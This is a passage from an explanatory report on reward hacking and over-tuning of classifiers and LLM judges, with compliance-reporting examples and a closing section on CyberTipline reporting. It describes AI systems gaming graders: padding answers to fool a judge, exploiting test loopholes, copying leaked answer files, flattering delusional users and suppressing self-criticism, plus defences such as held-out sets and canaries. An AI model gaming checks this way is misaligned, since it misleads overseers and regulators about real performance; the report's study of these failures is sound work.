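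In one reversal, the judges had 4 billion parameters, and the gold model's verdicts gave each policy an Elo rating, a score based on pairwise contests. The policy trained with the reasoning judge climbed to 803 and then dropped to 501, while the policy trained with the quick judge peaked at 961. An earlier, less accurate version of a reasoning judge could also train a policy better than the finished version. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning itself may not have caused the difference. Their results still show that a judge can pass validation on old drafts and be a bad choice for training the system that writes new ones.

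### Checking against exact answers

Some recent experiments use tasks with known right answers, so their results don't depend on a gold model being right. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems. An LLM judge read each solution alongside the correct answer and marked it from 1 to 5. Without any safeguard, the judge's marks rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The models began to fill their solutions with stray brackets and invented web-page tags, which earned high marks for wrong answers.

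Ackermann and colleagues also ran the training with an exact check of the final answer instead of the judge. The table gives true accuracy on new problems for policies with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters.

| | LLM judge, 0.5B | LLM judge, 1.5B | Exact check, 0.5B | Exact check, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
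| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Training against the judge destroyed nearly all of the larger policy's initial ability. The judge had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably be harder to exploit. But this judge had access to the correct answer, which no grader of suspicious activity reports has.

Even when the check is exact, optimisation can favour the easier parts of a task. On harder mathematics problems, a policy trained without a safeguard kept improving after step 250 on the questions that were already easiest for it, from 87.0% to 87.9%, but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest group. These differences are small, but they would not be visible in an average score.

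The collapse was also large in a programming study. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, rewarded models for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that the test software treats as equal to anything. Their main model's pass rate rose to 86% on the incomplete tests, but on the complete tests it peaked at 49% around training step 100 and then fell to 12%.

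Beigi and colleagues looked for warning signs before the collapse. At intervals they showed the model a finished program and asked whether it solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The model first learned to judge correctness, then to predict what the tests would accept, and later to explain how to exploit them. A combined score for these abilities passed its warning level about 40 steps before the model began to use the loopholes regularly. Some versions of the model scored high on these questions while exploiting a loophole less than 5% of the time, and 20 steps later they exploited one 37% of the time. Beigi and colleagues set the warning level after seeing the data, though nearby levels give the same order of events.

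A judge can also be too weak to optimise against. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) studied the conversion of pictures of tables into text, which software can check against the correct table. A model revised its work on 748 tables, drawn from two sets, over eight rounds using an LLM judge's comments. Some revisions were better than the originals, but almost no method of using the judge's scores identified them more reliably than chance on both sets. Nobody had trained a model to fool the judge; its scores carried too little information about which version was best, and making it harder to exploit would not fix that.

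### Optimising instructions instead of weights

Many institutions use a model they cannot retrain, so they adjust only its instructions. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, studied what happens when software optimises those instructions against a flawed score. In their method, one language model performs a batch of tasks under a given prompt. A second, more capable model reads the outputs and their scores, then proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same tasks, the method adds it to a pool of prompts for further revision.

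Researchers built three test environments, each with a proxy reward that the optimiser had access to and a hidden true reward. Both rewards range from 0 to 1.

- **Hinted exam questions.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions come with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a fake piece of grading code. The proxy pays for the hinted answer where there is a hint and for the correct answer otherwise. The true reward always pays for the correct answer.
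- **Users with delusional ideas.** A user asks about a false belief, and notes on past chats reveal whether that user trusts AI or doubts it. With trusting users, the proxy pays for agreement. With sceptical users, it pays for a sensible reply, for instance one that explains the lack of evidence. The true reward applies the sensible criteria to everyone.
- **Word chains.** The model links two words through common phrases and must then list possible flaws in its own chain. The proxy grader reads the whole reply, so admitting a flaw can lower the score. The true reward averages two marks, one for the chain with all commentary removed and one for genuine self-criticism.

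| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Exploited the flaw when possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted exam questions (six kinds of hint) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Users with delusional ideas | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

These figures are for the prompts with the highest proxy reward. In these runs, Biddulph and Carroll told the optimising model to look for exploits, because it seemed reluctant to suggest any. They also designed each environment to contain an exploit. The table therefore shows how wide the gap can become, but it can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary prompt optimiser would produce one.

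The word-chain task is the most similar to drafting regulatory reports. The best prompt told the model to state "Valid." confidently for each connection and never to express doubt about its answer. A grader that marks down uncertainty in a draft side-effect report would likewise reward leaving out doubts, and the regulator would not be warned that a fact was uncertain.

Biddulph and Carroll used LLM judges to decide whether a reply exploited the flaw and whether a prompt described the exploit. Two people independently labelled 120 of these decisions. They agreed with each other 93% of the time, and the judges matched their labels 88% of the time. The judges matched the human labels more often on whether a prompt described the exploit (91%) than on whether a reply used it (80%). This check did not cover the reward scores, though on the exam questions those come from an answer key.

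### Remedies and their limits

A KL penalty subtracts points from a policy's score as the policy moves away from the original. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty stopped the policy earlier but made no measurable difference to the true score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Ackermann and colleagues compared policies at the end of training, where stopping early can matter a great deal. With the LLM judge, the larger policy reached 55.5% accuracy with the penalty and 1.9% without it. With the exact check, which left little to exploit, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. Setting the penalty's strength well requires some idea of where the true score peaks, which takes reference labels to find.

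Ensembles combine several graders in the hope that an answer one grader overrates will not be overrated by the others. Coste and colleagues tested this with a gold model in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-*n* selection with up to 12,500 candidates, using the lowest score or the penalised average prevented any visible over-optimisation. The simple average did not prevent it when 25% of the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the penalised average reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

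*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score with a different family of models. It also found that a single grader with three separate outputs performed about as well as three full graders, which take more computing power to run.

An ensemble offers little protection against a mistake that all its members make. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a study of LLM judges, cites work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate hacking". It also reports that the judging errors it studied carry over from one family of models to another, so a bank that buys judges from three vendors may get less independence than it expects.

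**Gradient regularisation** discourages the policy from settling where its score is fragile. If *J* is the expected proxy score, the gradient ∇*J* measures how steeply that score changes when the policy's weights change slightly. Training then maximises

*J* − γ‖∇*J*‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks. A wrong answer may earn full marks with one odd arrangement of brackets and lose them with another, whereas a correct answer should keep its marks when the wording changes.

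The method gave the highest accuracy in every column of the mathematics table. It also won the most comparisons in tests of general chat answers, with a win rate of 59.2% for the largest policy against 52.8% with a KL penalty. It added little computation. On one task, each update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. Even with the method, a weak judge trailed an exact check by 8 to 15 percentage points. The supporting theory assumes that similar answers deserve similar scores, but a single wrong digit can make two similar answers deserve different ones. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour an exploit whose score is broad and stable. Padding every report with the same reassuring boilerplate might be such an exploit.

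An optimised prompt is written in ordinary language, so it can be edited. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the instructions that described the exploit and keep the rest. In the word-chain environment, this raised the true reward from 0.39 to 0.49 on average and cut the exploitation rate from 47% to 25%. The proxy reward fell, as expected, since part of it had come from cheating. The other two environments showed the same pattern.

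When Biddulph and Carroll gave the editor only a general definition of cheating, the word-chain exploitation rate stayed at 43%. The editor did not flag an instruction to leave out criticism, because it had not been told that users had asked for criticism. In the other environments, general definitions worked about as well as specific ones. Deleting the obviously suspect sentence from a prompt can also leave subtler cues that encourage cheating. A prompt that only described the model as a logic engine interacting with a grading script still made the model copy the script's answer more often.

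Reading a prompt usually reveals more than reading a trained model's reasoning. In one comparison on word chains, prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit 93% of the time when the optimiser had looked for exploits, and 32% of the time in the single run where it had not. The reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning described it 1% of the time. However, Wahi reported a change in vocabulary that a judge favoured even though it did not improve the work, and this change would probably survive an edit meant to remove cheating because it doesn't look like cheating. Prompts also earned less proxy reward than reinforcement learning in two of the three environments, so a developer who wants the highest score has a reason to retrain the model instead.

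Retraining the proxy on new labels is meant to correct the faulty score directly. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of doing this *k* times during optimisation. If each round starts afresh with the same α and β, the final true score rises by β*d* log *k*. With β = 0.25, *d* = 4 and four rounds, the extra gain is about 1.4 standard deviations. They did not test this prediction, and it must fail for very large *k*, because each round then covers a tiny distance, where the formula does not hold.

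Beigi and colleagues tested repairs. When they closed two of the three loopholes partway through training, the model shifted to the remaining one, and exploitation reached 49% to 61% depending on which loophole was left open. Rewarding the model on the complete tests worked much better, cutting exploitation from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. But the model could still explain the loopholes, and when the researchers restored the faulty tests, it resumed regular exploitation in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A company that corrects a grader and later restores an old version could see exploitation return just as quickly.

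### When the true score comes from another model

A gold model makes measurement easier because it leaves out the difference between its own verdicts and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and they also note that reward models may share errors. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate the same kind of answer, that answer counts as an improvement and the experiment understates the gap. This likely happened in their riddle example, where the proxy's top choice among 30,000 candidates was an answer about a pothole. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge answer.

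Raychev and colleagues derived their gold model from votes on Reddit stories, and it matched those votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They had no human judgements of the stories their policies wrote after optimisation, so the 79% does not measure the gold model's accuracy on them. A smaller check with a different model as the reference was inconclusive. In the chat experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the same commercial model supplied the training preferences and judged the results. The collapses in mathematics and programming are firmer evidence because an answer key or a full set of tests exposed them.

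None of these experiments tested a live reporting system. They mostly optimised systems that write text, while a reporting classifier often has only two possible outputs and very few reportable cases in its data. Their tasks also stayed fixed during training, whereas money launderers can change their behaviour. A compliance team that tries thirty versions of a classifier applies much less optimisation pressure than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, which should make its gap smaller. But the team also has far fewer trustworthy labels, which should make the peak come earlier. The fitted curves can't be used to determine which effect is larger, because nobody has estimated α and β for such a team.

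## What happens when a classifier is tuned until it passes its test?

A team that tries many versions of a classifier and keeps the one with the best test score will usually overrate it, even if all the versions are equally good. This is another example of regressional divergence, because the version with the highest score tends to be the luckiest.

### The best of fifty variants

Suppose a classifier decides 90% of all cases correctly, and a team tests it on 200 cases chosen at random. The standard error, the typical distance between the test score and the true accuracy, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. Scores from many such tests would average 90%, but a single test could easily give 88% or 92%.

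Now suppose the team has 50 variants, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and their test scores vary independently. The highest of 50 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring variant should score about 94.8%, which is 4.8 points above its true accuracy. An exact calculation gives 4.5 points, because a score near 90% has less room to rise than to fall. The table shows the bell-curve approximation for other numbers of variants and a larger test.

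| Equally good variants tried | Inflation with 200 test cases (points) | Inflation with 2,000 test cases (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.2 |

More test cases help, but recall is measured only on the truly reportable ones. If 0.5% of complaints are reportable, as at the invented company, experts would have to label about 40,000 randomly chosen complaints to find 200 reportable ones.

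Teams normally test all their variants on the same cases, which reduces the inflation because variants of one classifier tend to make the same mistakes. If the test happens to contain many easy cases, all 50 variants score high together, and that luck does not affect which one is chosen. The choice depends only on cases that some variants get right and others get wrong. If ρ is the correlation between any two variants' scores, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Two variants with independent errors would differ on about 36 of the 200 cases, with one right and the other wrong. If they differ on only seven, ρ is about 0.8 and the expected inflation falls from 4.8 points to 2.1. The luck they share still affects the winner's score, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

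*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that modern image classifiers are very similar, and that this similarity, both in theory and in experiments, allows a test set to be reused more before scores become inflated. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) also found similarity among the best entries in a public contest to predict the quality of photographs. These entries failed on roughly the same pictures, and there was little sign of inflated scores.

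A held-out test becomes less reliable when a team uses earlier test results to build its next version. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed this using data whose features had no real relationship to the labels. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random features and a label chosen by a coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 that looked strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

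The standard error on 10,000 cases is half a point, so choosing a classifier that scored well by luck could not produce an error of 13 points. Each feature had a tiny chance correlation with the held-out labels, and combining hundreds of features added those correlations together.

### Automatic tuning on ten test suites

Software can try variants much faster than people can, and it can find ones that score well by luck or by exploiting faults in the test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report, describes several months of automatic prompt tuning in working systems, where an optimiser kept whichever prompt scored best on a suite of test cases. Nine of the ten suites concerned legal and commercial review, such as whether a contract clause broke a company's policy. The tenth asked an LLM judge to rate the quality of computer code from 1 to 5. Wahi sorts the failures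 into four classes, according to whether the fault lay in the scoring software, the reference labels, cheating by the tuned system or the judge.

A fault in the scoring software let the optimiser improve the code judge's measured accuracy by deleting its rubric. The judge's ratings had differed from the reference ratings by 0.96 points on average. After the optimiser replaced the rubric with a placeholder, the judge wrote prose without ratings, and the software silently recorded each missing rating as a 3. The original judge had given too many 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings, and the average error fell to 0.92. The system adopted the empty prompt, and a human audit later revealed why its score had improved.

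A reporting classifier could fail in the same way. If the software records "do not report" whenever it cannot read the classifier's answer, a version that produces only gibberish would score 99.5% on the complaints company's cases.

Scoring software can also reject good answers. In Wahi's compliance suites, a system had to quote the offending passage, and it passed only if its quotation and the reference quotation shared at least half of their combined words. Suppose the reference is a 60-word clause and the system quotes only the 25 words that matter. The overlap is 25/60, or 42%, so the system fails. Optimising for this rule can therefore favour systems that quote more boilerplate.

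In another case, a program that imported reviewers' decisions marked a clause as compliant unless it found a particular string in the record, even where the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required. The system under test correctly flagged the omission, but because the reference label was wrong, the test counted this as a false positive. To remove the "error", the optimiser deleted the tax-compliance rules from the system's prompt. In an ordinary test, a wrong label distorts the result for one case, but here it led to a change that would affect every later contract. A bank runs the same risk if its database records every alert with no decision on file as "not suspicious".

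The most inflated scores came from systems copying the expected answers. In early tests, the systems could read files in their working folder, including those answers, which had been saved from previous runs. Wahi then removed the file access and ran the suites again.

| Suite | Cases | Score with access to answers | Score without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 100% | 68.1% |
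| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100% | 35.3% |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 100% | 70.6% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Policy placement | 9 | 100% | 88.9% |

Such a leak can produce a perfect score before any tuning. Tuning makes it more dangerous, because an optimiser will favour any prompt that leads the system to use the leaked answers more often. Wahi puts such leaks in the same class as the prompt described earlier, which raised its score by adopting vocabulary that the judge rated highly.

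Even when nobody was cheating, the LLM judges' errors were biased in one direction. One judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, although it would run out of memory under sustained use. The human expert gave it 1. Another judge failed a system because it flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal rather than a stray semicolon.

Wahi tried to fix the code judge over six rounds. Stricter definitions and extra rules never raised its rate of exact agreement with the reference ratings above the initial 46.3%. Making it write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9% and cut the average error from 0.67 to 0.57. Wahi treats this as evidence that constraining a judge works better than instructing it. But the judge matched the reference ratings on only three more of the 54 code directories (28 instead of 25), so the improvement in agreement could be due to chance.

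The clearest sign of over-tuning in the study is a judge prompt that reached 80% agreement on the 15 directories used to tune it but only 51.9% on all 54. With 15 cases the standard error is about 13 points, so selection could explain much of the difference. The labels may also explain some of it, because senior engineers scored 15 of the directories and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that this treats a language model's labels as ground truth, which the rest of the paper argues against.

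These cases show that such failures happen in practice, but they can't be used to estimate how often. One engineer built and ran all the systems, using a single family of models, and most test suites had fewer than 20 cases. Outsiders can't repeat the tests because the systems run on private infrastructure. The examples of the deleted rubric and the deleted tax rules are still persuasive because readers can trace cause and effect in each without relying on a statistical estimate.

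### A judge that is given the rules

Training against a judge can also go well. In *Judging by the Rules*, Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026) built CALLM, a model that checks the statements companies must publish about slavery in their supply chains. It classifies whether a sentence meets a criterion of Australia's Modern Slavery Act, such as that the board approved the statement. A second model, CA-Judge, uses expert-written rules for that criterion to score CALLM's reasoning and answer from 0 to 1.

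CALLM's training reward has four equally weighted parts: the right format, the required tags, the correct yes-or-no label and the judge's score. Because the correct label is part of the reward, CALLM can't earn the full reward with persuasive reasoning for a wrong answer.

The extended version, *Judging by the Rules* (2025), reports reward hacking in early runs with a weak KL penalty, where the model collected reward by writing extremely long, poor answers. A penalty 40 times as strong almost eliminated this. A model could also have been right more than 99% of the time by always answering "no", because fewer than 1% of sentences met the approval criterion. Xu and colleagues therefore trained on equal numbers of positive and negative sentences but kept the natural imbalance in the test data.

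CALLM's answers received an average score of 0.74 from CA-Judge, against 0.53 for those of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. This comparison is not an independent check, because training had rewarded CALLM for high CA-Judge scores.

Five volunteers also compared answers from CALLM and GPT-4o without knowing which model wrote which, and preferred CALLM by 200 votes to 70. This is better evidence, but the volunteers used the same criteria as CA-Judge, and none was a domain expert, though two had some knowledge of the subject. The study also did not compare CALLM with a version trained without the judge, so it does not isolate the judge's contribution.

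Xu and colleagues add that the volunteers and CA-Judge favoured the same model on seven of the nine criteria, which they call strong agreement. But the extended version shows that CA-Judge favoured CALLM on all nine, so a judge that automatically favoured CALLM would have agreed with the volunteers just as often.

The most independent check used reference labels on statements kept out of training. It measured F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. CALLM averaged 0.639 and GPT-4o averaged 0.617. The same base model as CALLM, trained without the judge, averaged 0.559 and did worse than CALLM on every criterion. CALLM also beat the version without the judge on British statements (0.620 against 0.560) and Canadian ones (0.617 against 0.589).

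Optimising against this judge therefore seems to have improved performance on the real task, at least until training stopped. But some of CALLM's advantage may come from extra training. It started from the finished version without the judge, which had trained for up to 2,000 steps, and then trained for another 5,000 with the judge's marks included. A fairer comparison would have given the version without the judge 5,000 more steps as well.

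### A series of harmless-looking updates

Classifiers usually change after they first pass their test. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers of medical software update approved products under a plan agreed in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines how such plans could let quality decline through "bio-creep".

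The term comes from drug trials. Regulators may approve a new drug if trials show that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug only has to come within a small margin of the latest one, the losses can add up. Suppose the complaints company allows each update to its classifier to lose up to one point of recall in exchange for higher specificity. After ten updates, recall could fall from 90% to 80%, even though every update followed the rule.

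Noisy tests can cause a decline even without such an allowance. Suppose an update is one percentage point less accurate than the current version, and the two differ on about seven of 200 test cases. The update will still score at least as well as the current version about 29% of the time. A team that approves it makes the classifier slightly worse and lowers the standard for the next update.

Feng and colleagues simulated a developer whose updates slowly made the classifier worse. Each update lowered either recall or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating which one fell. The rules allowed a loss of up to 5 points on one measure if the other improved. The table shows average results after 200 time periods.

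| Rule for approving an update | Final recall | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 78.1% |

The rule that compared each update only with the latest version approved about nine updates, and the classifier lost around seven points on both measures. The simulation was designed to produce bio-creep, so it shows how the rule can fail but not how often it would. In a second simulation, where updates alternated between improvement and decline, the same rule did well, ending at 80.1% on both measures. Comparing updates with the original version did worse, at 74.9%, because it let the developer discard improvements made since that version.

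Comparing each update with every approved version worked in both simulations. Feng and colleagues combined this rule with stricter statistical tests, which limit the expected number of bad approvals over a fixed period. The combined rule also delays good updates. In one simulation, the developer retrained a classifier on a growing set of data, and nearly all of its updates were improvements. Average recall over the whole period was 82.5% under the combined rule and 92.2% when every update went through immediately, though the final versions were about equally good.

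The strict rule's guarantee also assumes that the cases do not change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) identifies this as the main weakness of the earlier method. Feng and colleagues had themselves tested the rule on versions whose relative quality changed over time. It ended with a recall of 63.3%, while keeping the original classifier would have given 77.3%. If customers or criminals change their habits, a bank would need to check that its past test results still apply before relying on such a rule.

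Wahi's tuning system has a similar weakness. It keeps a change if the pass rate on the training cases is no lower than the previous version's, without testing whether the difference could be due to chance. On a suite of 17 cases, several slightly harmful changes could pass one after another.

### Protecting the held-out set

The usual defence against over-tuning is to keep some labelled cases out of the tuning process. Wahi splits each test suite that is large enough before tuning begins and keeps the split fixed. The models that propose changes receive neither the held-out cases nor the reasons for failures on them. After each round, Wahi reports only the overall pass rate on those cases, as a warning against over-tuning.

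A held-out set uses labelled cases that could otherwise be used for training. Wahi uses no held-out set for suites with fewer than 20 cases. In most of the others, it contains four to eight cases, so one case moves the score by 12 to 25 points. His best evidence comes from a suite of 100 cases, where tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. He considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two cases, and repeating a test often changed the result by one case.

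A held-out set also becomes less reliable as a team sees more scores from it. Replacing the set after every use would solve this but require a constant supply of new expert labels. Limited-feedback schemes keep one set reliable for longer by revealing less each time.

Blum and Hardt proposed **the Ladder** for public contests. It reveals a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is two points, the published score can improve at most 50 times between 0% and 100%, however many versions a team submits. Small random differences stay hidden, so nobody can collect and combine them.

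Blum and Hardt prove that this limits the damage. With *n* test cases and *k* submissions, the error in the best published score is at most of the order of

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

An ordinary scoreboard that shows precise scores can be wrong by on the order of √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test cases. With 4,000 test cases, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies this possible error by ten but raises the limit on the Ladder's error by only 13%.

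They tested the Ladder against a deliberate attack in which a contestant submits random answers, keeps those that score better than chance and combines them by majority vote. On an ordinary scoreboard, the combined answers scored far better than chance, though they were no better than chance on new cases. The Ladder's scores stayed close to the answers' true accuracy. On 1,785 real entries from the photograph contest, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original scoreboard. Scores in that contest had little inflation to begin with, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does not distort a ranking that is already sound.

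A team using the Ladder can't see improvements smaller than a set margin. One form of the Ladder sets this margin automatically from how much the results of two versions of the classifier differ. If two versions differ on seven cases in a 200-case test, an improvement has to reach three cases, or 1.5 points, before the team learns of it. Several smaller improvements would show up only once their total passed the margin.

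The scheme also assumes one account per contestant. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. If a bank lets three vendors tune against the same held-out set and share what they learn, it may need about three times as many cases.

**Thresholdout**, from Dwork and colleagues, uses the training score to avoid revealing the held-out one. For each version of a classifier, it works as follows:

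1. It compares the version's score on the training cases with its score on the held-out cases.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the team learns only that the scores roughly agree.
3. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise, which also slightly varies the cut-off for "close", stops a team from working out the effect of individual held-out cases. In the experiment with random features, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When Dwork and colleagues added 20 features that did carry information, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

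In return, the team gets less exact scores. With the settings in the experiment, a reported accuracy could be off by up to four points. The formal guarantee also needs a very large held-out set. If a team wants 50 scores to be within ten points of the truth with 95% probability, and sets a budget of ten, the theorem gives a set of about 13 million cases. Dwork and colleagues warn that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 cases and looser settings. A compliance team that copied the experiment's settings would be relying on the experiment instead of the proof.

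Blum and Hardt's result also suggests an easier practice, which is to use the held-out set only to check whether a new version clearly beats the previous best. A team that does this is in effect already following their Ladder algorithm. They suggest this as one reason heavy reuse of a test set sometimes does little harm.

### Impossible cases and separate approval

Neither scheme would have stopped Wahi's systems from reading the saved answers. The cheating came to light by accident, because the reference answer for one test case in the contract suite wrongly treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. The cheating systems gave the same answer, which no system would have reached from the contract alone.

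Wahi now plants such a case in his test suites and calls it a canary. A perfect score triggers an investigation before anyone trusts the result. A canary is easy to write and can reveal an unforeseen leak, but it catches only systems that have obtained the answers. A version that has learned which words the judge favours, or has simply been lucky, would fail the canary as a legitimate version would, and raise no alarm. Wahi also admits that a system that used the answers more selectively could fail the canary deliberately.

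A canary needs careful handling because its reference label is wrong by design. If it gets into the training cases, an optimiser may fit the classifier to the wrong label, as happened with the faulty tax label. If it gets into the figures a company gives its regulator, it slightly distorts them.

Another defence is to separate the power to propose a change from the power to approve it. In Wahi's PROCTOR system, one model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change to the prompt and a third, the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of them can run tests or edit the prompt. A coordinating agent does both, and fixed rules limit what it may accept. For example, the rules reject a draft that tells the system to open files or that adds more than one worked example, and the Teacher cannot overrule them.

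Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals over about 50 rounds of tuning. Six were changes that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the pass rate when the coordinator tested them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three were drafts that told the system to read files or run commands, and two were drafts that added too many examples. The last two were the deleted rubric and the canary that exposed the cheating. Counting the deleted rubric is generous, since Wahi says elsewhere that the automatic selection adopted it and only a human noticed.

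The six reversals show the limits of the Teacher's approval. The Teacher is an LLM judge that reads a proposed change without seeing its effects, and the model drafting the change has an incentive to make it persuasive. After a rejection, that model may try up to three times and has access to the earlier objections, so a later draft may be better or only more acceptable to the Teacher. Wahi's report does not compare PROCTOR with a tuning system that lacks these separations, so the benefit of the whole arrangement is unmeasured.

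Separate approval requires little extra computing but makes the process more complicated. In a run on the 100-case suite, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing a change used about 15,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, while running the test cases used about 45 million. The rules also have to be consistent with one another. PROCTOR's shared instructions allowed three new examples per round but its fixed check allowed only one, so a draft could follow the instructions and still be rejected. In a bank, the larger expense would probably be staff, because someone outside the tuning team has to keep the held-out labels, run the final test and have the authority to refuse a release.

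## What did a year of automated child-abuse reports show?

The evidence so far comes from experiments and test suites. The CyberTipline, the US channel for reports of child sexual exploitation, provides evidence from systems in daily use. Companies that file reports and people who receive them have both publicly described what went wrong in 2025. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress established, runs the CyberTipline. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* puts the year's total at 21.3 million reports. Just over 300 companies filed nearly all of them, and members of the public filed about 170,000.

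### What the law requires

PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* explains that a platform must report the abuse material it knows about but does not have to search for any. Since 2018, the U.S. Code has left the contents of a report to the platform's "sole discretion", so a platform can omit the suspect's identity, the location and the file itself. Lauren Coffren (2025) of NCMEC told a Senate committee that platforms have no obligation to submit "timely, substantive, consistent information".

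In May 2024, the U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act* (REPORT Act) extended platforms' reporting duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement (using the internet to draw a child into sexual activity). For a company with at least 100 million monthly users, the maximum fine for knowingly failing to report rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for a first offence and from $300,000 to $1 million for a repeat. Companies must now keep the contents of their reports for a year instead of 90 days. The act also lets NCMEC publish guidelines on recognising trafficking and enticement, but it adds no rule about what a report must contain.

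Software has much more room for error when detecting enticement than when detecting known images, because it has to interpret a conversation and estimate the participants' ages instead of matching an image against a list. Enticement reports reached 1.4 million in 2025, more than two and a half times the 2024 number. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) shows platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rising from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC considers the new figures a more realistic picture of the crime.

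### How a report reaches an investigator

NCMEC classes a report as a referral if it contains enough information for police to act on, usually user details, the imagery and a possible location. It classes a report as informational if the report contains too little information or concerns a viral image that companies have already reported many times. In 2025 NCMEC counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. Together these exceed the 21.3 million reports it received, so neither number is a simple share of that total.

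NCMEC then uses the location to choose an agency. About 77% of the year's reports concerned users outside the United States. NCMEC linked another 1.9 million to a particular US state and made them available to agencies such as the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, police units that specialise in these cases. More than 10% of company reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to locate the offence. Senate Judiciary Committee chair Charles Grassley (2026) cited about the same share for 2024.

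The numbers of reports filed and items flagged are proxies for the real target, which is cases that investigators can act on. A change in procedure can greatly alter these counts without changing the number of incidents. In March 2024 Meta began to combine reports of the same viral item. Souras, testifying for NCMEC to a House committee, said that the combined reports still covered every user and incident. NCMEC had expected a drop, and the CyberTipline's total fell from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, though other causes may have contributed. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns against using report counts to measure how common a crime is, how many children suffer abuse or how many cases police open.

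### Amazon's 1,098,047 reports

Amazon searches data from the public web for known abuse material before training AI models on the data. Its system calculates a hash of each file, a short code that depends on the contents, and compares it with the hashes of known material. A tool that accepts only identical hashes will miss slightly altered pictures. Many tools therefore use hashes that change little when the picture changes little, and accept any pair that is close enough. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures.

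Amazon chose a loose threshold on purpose. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, a company spokesperson described it as "over-inclusive" and said that it produced "a high percentage of false positives". The aim was to avoid missing anything. In a letter to Grassley that April, Amazon (2026) gave the results for 2025:

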